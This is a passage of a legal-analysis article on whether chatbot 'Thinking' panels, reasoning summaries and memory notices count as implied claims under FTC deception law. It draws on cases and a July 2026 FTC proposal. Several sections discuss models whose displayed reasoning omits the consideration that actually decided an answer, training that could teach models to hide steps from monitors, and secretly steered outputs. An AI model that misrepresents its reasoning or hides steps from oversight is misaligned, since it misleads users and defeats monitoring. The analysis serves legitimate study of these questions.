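# Displayed AI reasoning and memory as implied promises to users under consumer protection law

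## What reasoning and memory displays are, and how the law tests for deception

Many chatbots show text before the answer that the company presents as the model's reasoning. They also show notices, lists and switches concerning what the system has remembered or forgotten about the user. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers about what they sell, including through messages that a design conveys without stating them. It is unsettled whether the law covers these displays when they do not match what the system does. As of December 2026, there is no known judgment or enforcement action about a chatbot's displayed reasoning.

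In a hypothetical but ordinary exchange, a user with a bad back asks a chatbot which of two mattresses to buy and mentions in passing that her brother swears by the second. A panel labelled "Thinking" opens and fills over several seconds with sentences about firmness, back pain, the price difference and the two return policies, but it doesn't mention her brother. The panel then closes, and the chatbot recommends the second mattress on the grounds that it is firmer and easier to return. Below the answer is a small line that reads "Memory updated". When the user clicks on it, she finds a stored note that she has chronic back pain.

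The user cannot tell from the screen whether his remark decided the recommendation or had no influence on it. She also cannot tell whether the panel showed the model's own words or another model's summary of them, or whether the system will keep anything from the conversation besides the note about her back.

### How a reasoning display is produced

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, computing each new token from the text before it. Developers train reasoning models to use this by generating working text before the answer. In the working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. The technique began as a way of prompting models. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, recounts that researchers at Google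 Brain and the University of Tokyo found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by as much as 340%.

The model uses the trace as one of its inputs when it computes its answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says this improves results in mathematics, coding and long multi-step tasks. OpenAI says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so a five-sentence panel may stand in for many pages of reasoning. OpenAI bills these tokens as output. In a sample usage record in the June 2026 version of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

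A second step condenses the trace into a reasoning summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. OpenAI offers "concise" and "detailed" summarizers, depending on the model. In an example from its guide, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary, headed "Answering a simple question", is several sentences long and written in the first person. It describes the question as straightforward, mentions that Paris is known for its history, art and culture, and suggests that it might be nice to add "a hint of that charm". The answer after the summary is "The capital of France is Paris." A reader who did not know about the summarizer would naturally assume that the "I" in the summary is the model that answered.

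Whoever builds the interface makes the final decision about whether to show the text and what to call it. The companies' own sample code does not always label the summary as a summary. Anthropic's sample prints it after the word "Thinking". Google's guide to its Gemini models labels the same kind of text "Thought summary" in one sample and "Thought" in another.

OpenAI uses the language of thought in the menus and subscription plans of ChatGPT, its consumer product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a choice of "how much ChatGPT thinks", on a scale that runs from Instant through "Standard thinking" and "Extended thinking" to Extra High. Plus subscribers get the middle levels but not Extra High. Free and Go users get neither the middle levels nor Extra High, but they can use a separate control called Think. When OpenAI introduced the Think button in August 2026, it said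 that one billion people used ChatGPT each week.

### Which products show the trace itself

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides the raw trace. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* (August 2026 version), the programming interface returns the chain of thought in a field alongside the answer, and the feature is on by default. In one sample, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in the trace that it needs "to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function", and it then takes those steps in that order. An older DeepSeek page offers developers the trace to "view, display, and distill", where distilling means training another model on it.

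The large American companies withhold the raw reasoning. Anthropic is the most explicit, saying that what a developer sees is "never the raw chain of thought", and no setting changes that. On its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning through its interface either, though developers can opt in to a summary, according to its June guide. Google's interface returns only summaries of what the company calls the model's "raw thoughts". Google Cloud's *Thinking*, however, promises customers who use its Agent Studio a view of "the full thinking process". Either Agent Studio works differently, or "full" there means the whole summary.

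All of these guides are for developers, and a consumer app may show more or less than they describe. Models from the same company can also differ. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, does give access to the full reasoning text, as a developer noted in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

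Companies withhold the trace for reasons largely unrelated to how users would interpret it. Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. Asimov's Addendum attributes two motives to OpenAI. The first is to keep rivals from using published traces to train cheaper models. The second is to avoid the pressure to tidy traces during training that would come with publishing them. Tidying could teach the model to omit objectionable steps, which would make the trace unreliable for monitoring. If that second concern is sound, a published raw trace is not necessarily more informative.

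Model design may eventually matter more than disclosure policy. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with looped transformers, networks that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written tokens. The safety experts Fortune (2026) spoke to worried less about Astra than about successors whose reasoning steps nobody could read. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, considers it an open question whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought.

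### What a trace may be taken to report

Researchers call a trace or summary faithful when it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. The more a reader infers from a display, the more it must get right. On a weak reading, the panel in the mattress exchange means only that the model produced this text on the way to its answer. On a strong reading, the text gives every important consideration that decided the answer.

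If the brother's remark tipped the recommendation, the weak reading is still true, because the model did generate sentences about firmness and returns before it answered, but the strong reading is false, because the trace omits a decisive consideration. The strong reading would be false even if the trace improved the answer. The sentences about return policies may have helped the model compare the two products properly, while the brother's remark still made the difference. Experimenters have measured how often such omissions occur, and the results vary by model and task.

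Even the weak reading is literally false when Anthropic shows a summary, because the answering model didn't write the words on the screen. A charitable version would be that the model produced a longer text and the summary condenses it fairly. But the summary adds a second possible source of error, since it may not accurately reflect the trace, which itself may not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. Asimov's Addendum complained in 2025 that outsiders had no tools to check the summary against the trace and few to check the trace against that process.

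The companies' own descriptions fall at different points between the two readings. Anthropic calls the displayed text "a readable summary of Claude's reasoning" and states that summarization preserves the key ideas. Google cautiously says in one place that thought summaries "offer insights" into the model's internal process. In its debugging advice, it comes close to the strong reading, telling developers that they can see from the summaries how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it wrote that the hidden trace would let the company "read the mind" of the model, but only assuming the trace was "faithful and legible". Most consumers will have seen none of these statements and have only the panel and its label to go by.

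### Memory displays

A memory display is any notice, list, switch or delete button that shows users what the system has stored, uses or has erased. ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026 version) describes the features in some detail.

Saved memories are notes about the user that the system supplies to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT creates them when a user asks it to remember something, and sometimes without being asked, when it classifies a detail as useful context. OpenAI stores them separately from the chats, so deleting the conversation about the mattress does not delete the note about the user's back.

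ChatGPT's chat history reference feature draws on past conversations without listing each item as a saved memory. The information ChatGPT takes from them can change over time, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on it. When a user turns the feature off, OpenAI schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days but does not delete the chats.

The update notice is the shortest of these displays, a two-word line in the conversation indicating that the system has just created or changed a stored note. OpenAI's article explains the settings menu at length but does not describe such a notice, so a user who sees one has to infer its scope from those two words.

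OpenAI gives users two ways to review what ChatGPT remembers. A memory summary gives a high-level view of what ChatGPT may draw on, and a Sources list, which can appear below an answer, shows which chat, note or file contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave details out and that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The second warning applies to reasoning as well as memory, since a Sources list is a partial explanation of an answer.

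Temporary chats do not create or update memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one. OpenAI may also make limited use of safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, and the personalization settings do not turn this off.

Deletion controls differ in what they delete more than their wording suggests. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but deletes nothing from the original source. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the summary shows but not the past chats. To remove a remembered fact, a user must delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any other copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. These are the documented rules, and testing is needed to establish what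 deletion removes in practice.

### The FTC's test for deception

In the United States, the central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC enforces and which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The standard account of what the FTC treats as deceptive is still its Policy Statement on Deception (the Deception Statement), an October 1983 letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. The FTC (1983) drew a three-part test from its past cases. There must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

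Two commissioners dissented from the letter. The Commission nevertheless appended it to a 1984 decision, Cliffdale Associates, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in Kraft v. FTC in 1992, according to a course outline from the NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers. The FTC (2016) restated the test in its policy on deceptively formatted advertisements. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the same three-part test to govern enforcement for AI products, in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), its commentary on a July 2026 FTC proposal.

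#### Representation, omission or practice

A representation can be express or implied. An express claim states its message outright, while an implied claim is one that reasonable consumers infer from words, images or design. To identify implied claims, the FTC examines the whole display, including which elements appear next to each other. Its best-known example is an old Listerine label, on which the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" came immediately before a reference to colds and sore throats. The Commission held that placing these phrases together implied that the mouthwash cured colds, even though the label did not say so.

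When the FTC cannot tell what a representation implies by examining it, it wants outside evidence of what consumers understand, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a copy test, which is a controlled survey of the message people take away. In the Leonard Porter case of 1976, the Commission dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand. The Commission would not infer that belief from the objects alone.

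A seller need not disclose everything a customer would find useful, but omitting a fact is deceptive when what the seller did convey, even if literally true, creates a reasonable belief that the missing fact would correct.

In the mattress exchange, "Memory updated" is close to an express claim that the system's stored record has changed. At most, it implies that the record now holds the visible note and nothing else from the conversation. The reasoning panel has a one-word label. Anyone alleging that the company presented the panel as giving the deciding considerations would have to find that message in the label, the first-person sentences and the text's position just before the answer, much as the Commission did with the Listerine label. Leaving out the brother's remark would then be the alleged omission. The company could cite the Alaskan crafts case and insist on evidence that users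 draw any such message.

#### Likely to mislead reasonable consumers

The FTC has to show that deception is likely, not that anyone was actually deceived. But a company is not liable for every misunderstanding. The Deception Statement repeats a 1963 example in which a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A baker in another country does not deceive them by using the name. Still, an interpretation can be reasonable without being the only one, or even the most common. If a display conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A material practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive.

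When a seller aims a message at a particular group, the Commission considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so it would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors with a doctor's knowledge in mind. It considers the net impression of the whole message, and accurate fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading headline. It generally does not challenge puffery, the vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it rejected a company's defense that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery.

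A developer who has read Anthropic's guide knows that the text is a summary written by another model. The mattress buyer, a member of the general public, very likely does not know this, and the guide does little to inform her. If she takes the panel on the strong reading, the dispute is over whether she resembles the person who believes all Danish pastry is made in Denmark or belongs to a significant minority of sensible people. According to the Deception Statement, the FTC is slower to bring cases over inexpensive, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie about them. The buyer can judge the mattress by sleeping on it, but she has no comparable way to check the panel or the contents of the memory store.

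#### Materiality

The Commission presumes that express claims, implied claims the seller intended to make, and claims about a product's central characteristics are material, though the seller can rebut this presumption. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. For other claims, it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that a product with the feature costs more than a comparable one without it. A claim can be material even if it affects conduct other than a purchase. For example, the FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate oil filter installation instructions that owners would read after buying the car. Once the Commission finds a claim material, it treats injury as likely and requires no separate proof of it.

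The product here is the chatbot, so the displays matter if they affect the user's decisions to pay for it, rely on it or confide in it. The memory notice concerns a fact about her health, and she may decide what to disclose next based on what she believes the system has kept. The panel may lead her to accept the recommendation without checking it elsewhere, or it may make no difference to someone who wanted a quick answer. Price is ambiguous evidence because, although OpenAI reserves its higher thinking levels for some paid plans, subscribers to those plans are paying for more reasoning, but not necessarily for an accurate view of it.

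None of the three parts requires intent to deceive. A company could violate Section 5 even if it sincerely believed its summaries were faithful or had never considered how users interpret them. But intent can be strong evidence. The FTC presumes an interpretation is reasonable if the company meant to convey it, and infers materiality when a company meant to make an implied claim. An internal design document showing that a company wanted users to adopt the strong reading of the panel would therefore do much to establish reasonableness and materiality, the two points hardest to prove from the screen alone.

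## The case for treating a display as a claim: past cases and the FTC's 2026 proposal

The case for treating chatbot displays as claims starts from the idea that a false statement on a screen inside a product can deceive a customer just as one on the box or in an advertisement can. On this view, "Memory updated" and a panel of first-person reasoning are the company's own factual statements about what its system has just done. Section 5 covers "acts or practices" in general, and the FTC's complaint against Volkswagen over oil filter instructions concerned text that owners read after they had paid.

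Interfaces may deserve less leeway than advertisements. People discount sales talk, which is why the law tolerates puffery, but they have little reason to discount a status line. "Memory updated" reports an event, and only the company can check whether it happened. Users also see these displays while making decisions. The mattress buyer reads the panel just before she picks a mattress, and she sees the memory notice just before she decides whether to mention her medication. The company could also have shown her nothing, which is already Anthropic's default for developers who use its newer models.

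### Hartzog on design as promise

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog has developed this way of reading design at length. In the 2011 article *Website Design as Contract*, Hartzog observed that courts deciding what a website had promised its users almost always looked to the terms of use or the privacy policy, which few users read, and rarely to the privacy settings, which users see and act on. Hartzog argued that courts should be willing to count such features as part of the agreement. On this view, if a site offers a "friends only" control and a user selects it before posting a photograph, the site has proposed a term and the user has accepted it, whatever the boilerplate says about sharing.

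Hartzog's 2018 book, *Privacy's Blueprint*, extends the argument from contract law to regulation. Design gives people information, as when a padlock icon suggests a secure connection, and makes some actions easier than others. Hartzog thinks lawmakers have paid too much attention to companies' written policies and too little to the design of their products. His earlier article, *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), applied the FTC's deception authority to consumer robots, including ones that seem to act on their own while a hidden person operates them. That last example is similar to the reasoning panel because in both cases the customer may be wrong about what produces the behavior she sees.

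However, a promise and a factual claim have different legal consequences. Someone who sues for breach of contract generally has to show an agreement and a loss, while the FTC can prove deception without either. Memory controls fit both theories, since a company that labels a switch "off" commits itself to how it will treat the user's data. A reasoning trace is at most a report of something that has already happened, so Hartzog's contract argument offers little help with it, and the case for liability has to rest on deception.

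### When a seller shows the customer a process

In FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive (1965), the Supreme Court considered a faked demonstration. In television commercials for Rapid Shave shaving cream, an announcer offered to prove the cream's moisturizing power on sandpaper. Moments after the cream was applied, a razor shaved the surface clean in a single stroke. The Commission found that this kind of sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking before it could be shaved. The surface on screen was plexiglass covered with sand. The advertisers explained that real sandpaper looked like plain colored paper on television.

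The Court identified three messages in the commercial: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that someone had run an experiment confirming this, and that viewers were watching the experiment for themselves. It upheld the Commission's finding that the third message was a material deception on its own. Using plexiglass without disclosing it would therefore have been unlawful even if the cream had worked as advertised. The Court compared this to falsely claiming that a product has received a testimonial, which deceives buyers even when the product deserves the praise. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, disagreed on this point. He thought the test should be whether the picture on the screen gave an accurate idea of the product, regardless of what went on in the studio.

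The mattress exchange has counterparts to all three messages. The company's display could convey that the second mattress is the better buy, that the model established this by weighing firmness and return policies, and that the user watched it do so. Under the reasoning in Colgate-Palmolive, a good recommendation would not excuse a false demonstration of how the system reached it. The case is most useful for this point, which counters the defense that users care only about the recommendation. The third message, that the user watched the model weigh the options, is the most open to challenge when another model wrote the text in the panel.

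The comparison is limited because the announcer said outright that he was proving something, while the panel bears only the word "Thinking". The Court also allowed props, as long as they don't serve as proof of a claim about the product. An advertiser may, for example, film mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights. A chatbot company could argue that its panel is such a prop, there to occupy the user during the wait. A fair reasoning summary is also more like an edited film of a real experiment than like the plexiglass, because it has a real trace behind it, whereas nobody had shaved the sandpaper in the way viewers saw.

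The FTC's 2019 case against Office Depot and Support.com involved software, and its facts are closer to displayed AI reasoning. For several years, Office Depot and OfficeMax stores offered customers a free computer check called PC Health Check, using a program from Support.com. The program first showed four questions, including whether the computer had become slow and whether it crashed often, and then ran a scan. According to the FTC, if the customer answered yes to any of the questions, the program reported symptoms of malware, whatever the scan found. Employees then used the report to sell repair services that could cost hundreds of dollars.

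The FTC alleged that the companies deceived customers by presenting the malware report as the product of a scan. Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million, and the FTC used the money for refunds. A similar case might recover less today, because the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC in 2021 that the provision the FTC had used to obtain such payments does not authorize them. The ruling did not change what counts as deception, and the agency can still seek refunds by a slower route.

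Office Depot's customers supplied the information that decided the result, then watched a process that appeared to produce it independently. If the brother's remark tipped the chatbot's recommendation, the mattress buyer is in much the same position, because her own aside decided the outcome while the panel listed firmness and returns as the reasons. Either display would lead a customer to give the result too much weight, since she thinks it is an independent check on her own suspicion.

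But someone wrote the rule linking the boxes to the malware warning, and the FTC alleged that both companies had known of concerns about the program since at least 2012. A language model can learn in training to follow a brother's opinion and leave it out of the trace, without an engineer writing a rule that tells it to. The omission may occur in only some conversations, and the company may not notice it in any particular one. Intent is not an element of deception, so the company could still be liable, but the FTC would lack the evidence that made the Office Depot case easy. The malware report was also false in itself, and customers paid for repairs because of it, whereas the second mattress may be perfectly good.

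A more recent settlement concerned a false account of how an AI product worked. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in August 2026 the FTC finalized orders against a media company and two marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The sellers told small businesses that the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations captured by smart devices. The FTC alleged that it actually relied on email lists resold by data brokers. The companies agreed to pay about $930,000 in total. The case shows that the FTC will treat a false description of a product's inner workings as deceptive, though here the sellers described the process explicitly and had invented it entirely.

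### Claims about storage and deletion

The FTC has more experience with false statements about what a company keeps. In 2014 it brought a complaint against Snapchat, which had said that photos and videos sent through its app would disappear after a few seconds. Recipients could keep them in several ways, such as opening the messages in other companies' apps, which ignored the timer, or connecting their phones to a computer and finding video files in an unprotected folder. Snapchat also told senders it would notify them if a recipient took a screenshot, but some recipients could easily avoid detection.

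The FTC based one of its allegations against Snapchat on the layout of a screen. The app's "Find Friends" feature invited users to enter their mobile number to find people they knew. The FTC alleged that this implied the app would collect only that number, when it also collected the names and numbers in the user's address book. Snapchat settled without a fine. It agreed to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to run a privacy program with outside monitoring for 20 years.

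Both parts of the complaint apply to memory displays. A user who learns to expect a "Memory updated" line whenever the system stores something may assume that no line means the system stored nothing, just as a Snapchat sender assumed that no screenshot notice meant nobody had taken a screenshot. That inference could be wrong when ChatGPT's chat history reference is turned on. "Find Friends" also supports the argument that a notice about one piece of data can imply that the company has collected no other. But Snapchat had also made express promises about disappearing messages in its advertising and its answers to common questions. An FTC complaint based only on the missing notice would have less support.

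Everalbum, the developer of the photo storage app Ever, settled with the FTC in 2021. The company had told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had said it would not apply facial recognition to users' photos unless they turned it on, but that the feature was on by default for most users, who for a time could not turn it off.

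The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. The deactivation claim is almost an exact precedent for a memory deletion button, assuming the button's wording conveys complete erasure and the company keeps the data. Most users would not expect "delete" to extend to models, as the order did. But the company accepted that remedy in a settlement, so it does not establish that "delete" ordinarily implies removing whatever a model has learned from the data.

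In 2023, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over partial deletion of user data from Alexa, its voice assistant. Amazon had told users that they could delete their voice recordings and the location data collected by the Alexa app. The government alleged that Amazon sometimes kept the written transcripts of deleted recordings and failed to remove location data from every place it was stored. It alleged deception and unfair practices under Section 5, along with violations of the federal rule on children's online privacy. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a $25 million civil penalty. The penalty was based on the children's privacy rule, since a first violation of Section 5 does not ordinarily carry a civil penalty.

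A transcript that remains after a user deletes a recording is much like a chat that remains after she deletes a saved memory. In both cases she has removed one copy of a fact and may believe she has removed them all. OpenAI has a defense that Amazon would not have on the facts alleged, because OpenAI's help article tells users about the other copies. The dispute would then be over the net impression the delete button gives and whether an explanation on another page corrects it.

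The Snapchat, Everalbum, Alexa and Office Depot cases all ended in agreed orders, so no court ruled on whether the displays were deceptive. The orders show what the FTC was prepared to allege and the companies were prepared to accept. Still, the FTC has repeatedly treated false statements about storage and deletion as deceptive, and it would need no new theory to treat a chatbot's inaccurate memory notice the same way.

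### Privacy switches

Two class actions against Google tested what users may expect from a privacy control, although neither was mainly about deception. Brown v. Google, filed in 2020, concerned Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. On Incognito's opening screen, Google told users that they could browse privately and that other people using the device would not see their activity. The screen also listed others who might still see it, such as websites, employers and internet providers. The plaintiffs complained that Google itself kept collecting data about their browsing through the advertising and analytics code it supplies to other websites.

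They sued for wiretapping, unauthorized access to computer data, invasion of privacy and breach of contract, none of which is a deception claim. Their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law came closest to consumer protection law. In August 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for Google without a trial. She found a genuine dispute over whether Google's writings, including the Incognito screen, amounted to an enforceable promise not to collect the data. Her approach is very close to Hartzog's 2011 proposal because she considered words in the interface alongside the formal policies. The parties settled before trial. Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of records and to change its disclosures, and the class received no damages.

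Rodriguez v. Google did reach a jury. It concerned Web & App Activity, a setting users could switch off. When they did, Google still received data from other companies' apps that contained its analytics code. Google argued that the data was not tied to users' identities and that the setting controlled only what it saved to their accounts. In September 2025 the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, a similar claim under California case law. It awarded about $425 million to a class of some 98 million users, but rejected the claim under California's computer data access statute. In January 2026 the judge refused to make Google give up a further $2.36 billion in profits.

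The jury in Rodriguez had to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's intrusion was highly offensive, but it did not have to find that Google had made a false statement. The wording of the switch mattered because it helped create that expectation of privacy. The same reasoning could apply to a user who turns off a chatbot's memory and later finds that it has drawn on her old conversations. It could also apply to narrower gaps, such as OpenAI's limited use of safety-related context regardless of the user's settings. But these privacy claims would not help the mattress buyer whose panel left out her remark about her brother. She typed the remark into the chatbot herself, and her complaint is that the company misinformed her about the remark's effect.

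Texas has since won a ruling against TikTok over a switch, under a statute that does prohibit deception. The state sued under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, alleging, among other things, that TikTok had said its "Restricted Mode" would filter out content inappropriate for minors when the filter often failed. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* reported in September 2026 that a Texas court had granted the state partial summary judgment and left relief and penalties for trial. The ruling helps the case for treating an inaccurate control as a false claim even if the control sometimes works, which matters for memory features and reasoning traces because their failures are also likely to be intermittent. But the state relied on TikTok's statements about the mode as well as on the switch, so the ruling does not show that a label alone would have been enough.

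### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

All these cases began with something a company said or showed about a particular feature. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory, under which AI companies make an implied promise about what their systems are designed to do. The proposal is the agency's clearest attempt so far to apply the law of implied claims to chatbot design.

The FTC's proposal arose from a dispute about state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. FTC (2026) announced the proposed statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and said the agency was concerned about companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Much of the document concerns Colorado's AI law, which the FTC thinks could push companies into such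 distortion. The FTC also contends that federal law overrides state requirements of this kind. Its reasoning for these positions is the part relevant to displays.

#### The implied promise and the evidence for it

The FTC begins with marketing, stating that AI companies have told consumers, both outright and by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a critical submission from a technology policy think tank, quotes this passage. The FTC infers from such marketing that consumers reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it, which usually include accuracy. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else departs from what it led consumers to expect. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering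 of AI Products and Services* (2026) quotes the FTC's conclusion that companies that steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive users unless they adequately disclose the steering.

The FTC would treat a distortion the same way whatever the company's reason for introducing it, including profit, shaping public opinion or complying with state law. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices".

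The proposal goes beyond the FTC's earlier AI cases. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, contrasts it with actions over alleged exaggerations of what a product could do, such as the one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Those claims were about performance, whereas the proposal concerns a promise about purpose, which a company could break even with a system that performs well on most tasks. The FTC had already used a very similar argument in February 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Public Comment*, when it warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users.

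The evidence for the implied promise is mostly advertising copy. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) lists some of the slogans the FTC took from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) adds Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC also cites Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for guidance about relationships, personal development and spirituality, as a sign of how widely users trust these systems.

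To show the extent of that trust, the FTC cites a figure that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. The figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic research, but the column's headline, as Sayyed cites it, refers to 91% of users. A share of users is different from a share of occasions, so the figure needs checking against the original research before anyone relies on it. Even if it is right, it shows only that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how the system produced them.

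The FTC infers the promise, without a copy test, from the slogans and from the general appeal of a product sold for solving problems, much as it interpreted the Listerine label by reading it. Critics, including Sayyed, reply that many of the slogans are puffery and that a promise this general needs survey evidence.

#### Hallucinations and other limits

The proposal does not treat hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical or resource limits, as deceptive. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, describes the proposal's target as a deliberate design decision to put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users. The exemption for hallucinations follows from how the FTC worded the promise. A company that says it aims for the best output within technological constraints has not broken that promise when those constraints cause a mistake.

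In a passage quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the FTC also accepts that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with qualities such as clarity and succinctness, and that they may ask for something deliberately inaccurate, for entertainment. In a footnote, it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect. In another, it concedes that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw", but it thinks a system forced to put a single ideological objective above everything else clearly crosses it.

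#### The disclosure standard

A company could avoid liability by telling users that its system gives certain objectives priority over what they ask for or would otherwise expect. Under the FTC's proposal, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and according to Frankfurt Kurnit, neither would a single notice that the company later moved into the fine print. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) explains that the further a disclosure departs from what consumers have come to expect, the more prominent it must be. A company that advertises accuracy everywhere would therefore have to make its disclosure of any exceptions correspondingly prominent. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal gives little guidance on what wording would satisfy the FTC.

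#### Its status

Comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposed policy statement with no effective date, and no final version is known as of early December. Finalizing it would not make it a rule. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case under the existing three-part test.

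### Extending the proposal to traces and memory notices

The FTC's 2026 proposal concerns steered outputs. Extending its logic to reasoning traces or memory displays is an inference, and how strong that inference is depends on why the display is inaccurate.

Suppose the maker of the second mattress had paid the chatbot company to favor its products, and the panel still showed only firmness and return policies. The recommendation would be a steered output in the FTC's sense. Even Szóka and colleagues, who think the First Amendment bars most of what the FTC proposes, accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. The panel would make the chatbot company's position worse, because a user who sees an apparently complete list of innocent reasons is less likely to suspect a payment than one who sees no explanation. Under the Deception Statement, leaving out the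 payment would be a strong example of an omission that leaves a false impression uncorrected.

If the brother's remark tipped the recommendation, nobody steered it, and the company could say that incomplete traces, like hallucinations, result from the current limits of the technology. The analogy is reasonable, but the FTC wrote the exemption for wrong answers, and the user's complaint here is about how the company presented its system. A carmaker that can't build an accurate fuel gauge isn't deceiving anyone by that failure alone, but it still decides whether to put an inaccurate gauge on the dashboard. Likewise, a company that knows its traces often leave out decisive considerations can choose whether to show the traces and what to call them. If its label leads reasonable users to the strong reading, a technical limit that explains the omission doesn't make the label true.

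A developer could deliberately steer a reasoning summary through its instructions to the model that writes it. If the developer trained that model to write whatever users found most reassuring, at the expense of what the trace contained, the summary would be an output steered away from the objective users expect. This example is hypothetical, and companies have legitimate reasons to leave material out, such as Anthropic's aim of preventing misuse. The proposal's exemption for cybersecurity limits suggests that the FTC might tolerate some withholding of that kind, but this would not necessarily allow a company to present the shortened text as complete.

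Anthropic's and OpenAI's caveats about summaries and Sources lists are in a developer guide and a help article, and the mattress buyer has probably read neither. If the "Thinking" panel does convey the strong reading, an explanation on a separate page looks much like the buried disclaimer the FTC rejects. If the FTC applied its disclosure standard here, the company would need to put the qualification in or beside the panel with every answer. Users might still not notice or understand it.

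The proposal matters less for memory displays, since the storage and deletion cases already cover them. Memory displays would also be covered under the narrower theory that Sayyed, a critic of the proposal, recommends. Sayyed objects to any attempt to police the quality or viewpoint of AI answers and would limit the theory to representations that someone can objectively verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted identified sources or avoided specified data. In ChatGPT, a Sources list would qualify as a representation about sources consulted, and a memory switch that the user has turned off would qualify as one about data avoided. A reasoning trace would qualify only to the extent that someone could establish what had actually produced the answer.

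## The case that the displays make no enforceable promise

Most of the published objections respond to the FTC's July 2026 proposal, so they, like the proposal, have to be extended to cover reasoning panels and memory notices. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021 and commented in a personal capacity, agrees with the FTC that Section 5 covers AI products, that a company's motive is no defense, and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. Sayyed disagrees with the FTC about how much it may infer from a slogan and what proof it needs. Other critics go further and deny that the FTC may judge what a chatbot writes.

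### Is "thinking" just puffery?

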